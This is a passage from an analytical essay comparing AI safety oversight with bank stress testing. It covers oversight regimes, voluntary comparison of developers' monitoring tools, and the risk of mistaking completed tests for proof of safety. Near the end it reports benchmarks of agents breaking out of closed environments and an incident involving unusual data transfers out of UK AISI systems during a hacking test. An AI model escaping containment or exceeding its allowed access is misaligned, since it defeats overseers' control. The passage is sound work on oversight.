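| METR's reviews | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Public criticism, after the developer's redactions |
| US voluntary framework | Leading models up to 30 days before release | Nothing under the framework itself, but the government has used export controls |
| EU AI Act | Documents and models, by law | Fines and restrictions on the model |
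| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No penalty |

### Comparing developers who can say no

The ECB's clearest finding came from counting how many banks planned to use the same way out of a crisis. Even without legal powers, an outside body can make some comparisons of this kind between AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Except where the report notes otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. UK AISI made a simpler comparison by running models from two developers through the same test of 100 scenarios.

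Developers find it much harder than banks do to share evidence directly. Cotra writes that companies have tried to do so privately and found it very difficult, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from what each publishes. This supports using an intermediary who collects developers' answers and publishes only the overall pattern. Developers could answer many useful questions, such as which contractor runs their tests and when someone last checked that the tests were isolated, without revealing much of commercial value.

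The larger problem is that developers who know of a flaw may decline to take part. Suppose ten developers rely on the same monitoring tool, and four of them have noticed a flaw in it. If those four decline, the intermediary will hear only from the six that believe the tool works. A bank supervisor would have the other four answers as well. Voluntary comparison can therefore reveal a shared weakness but can't rule one out. The EU has the best legal basis for obtaining the missing answers, and METR already gives its AI Office technical help.

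### Taking the exercise for proof

Bankers and AI developers are both tempted to treat a completed test as proof of safety. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress tests for 24 quarters in a row. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Without an outside review, readers could easily have accepted the report's conclusion.

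A reverse stress test can also mislead by looking more complete than it is. It includes only the causes the team thought of, but a table with evidence beside every assumption looks complete. The team can reduce this risk by recording what it did not examine and setting an expiry date for each piece of evidence. Even so, careful work on one assumption can make people less likely to question another.

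UK AISI is a good example because it knew so much about isolation. In March 2026 it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of closed environments, and in April it described what an agent had learned from inside one. In July the models in its own hacking test didn't need to break out, because it was standard practice at the time to give them internet access. UK AISI's security team discovered the incident when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.
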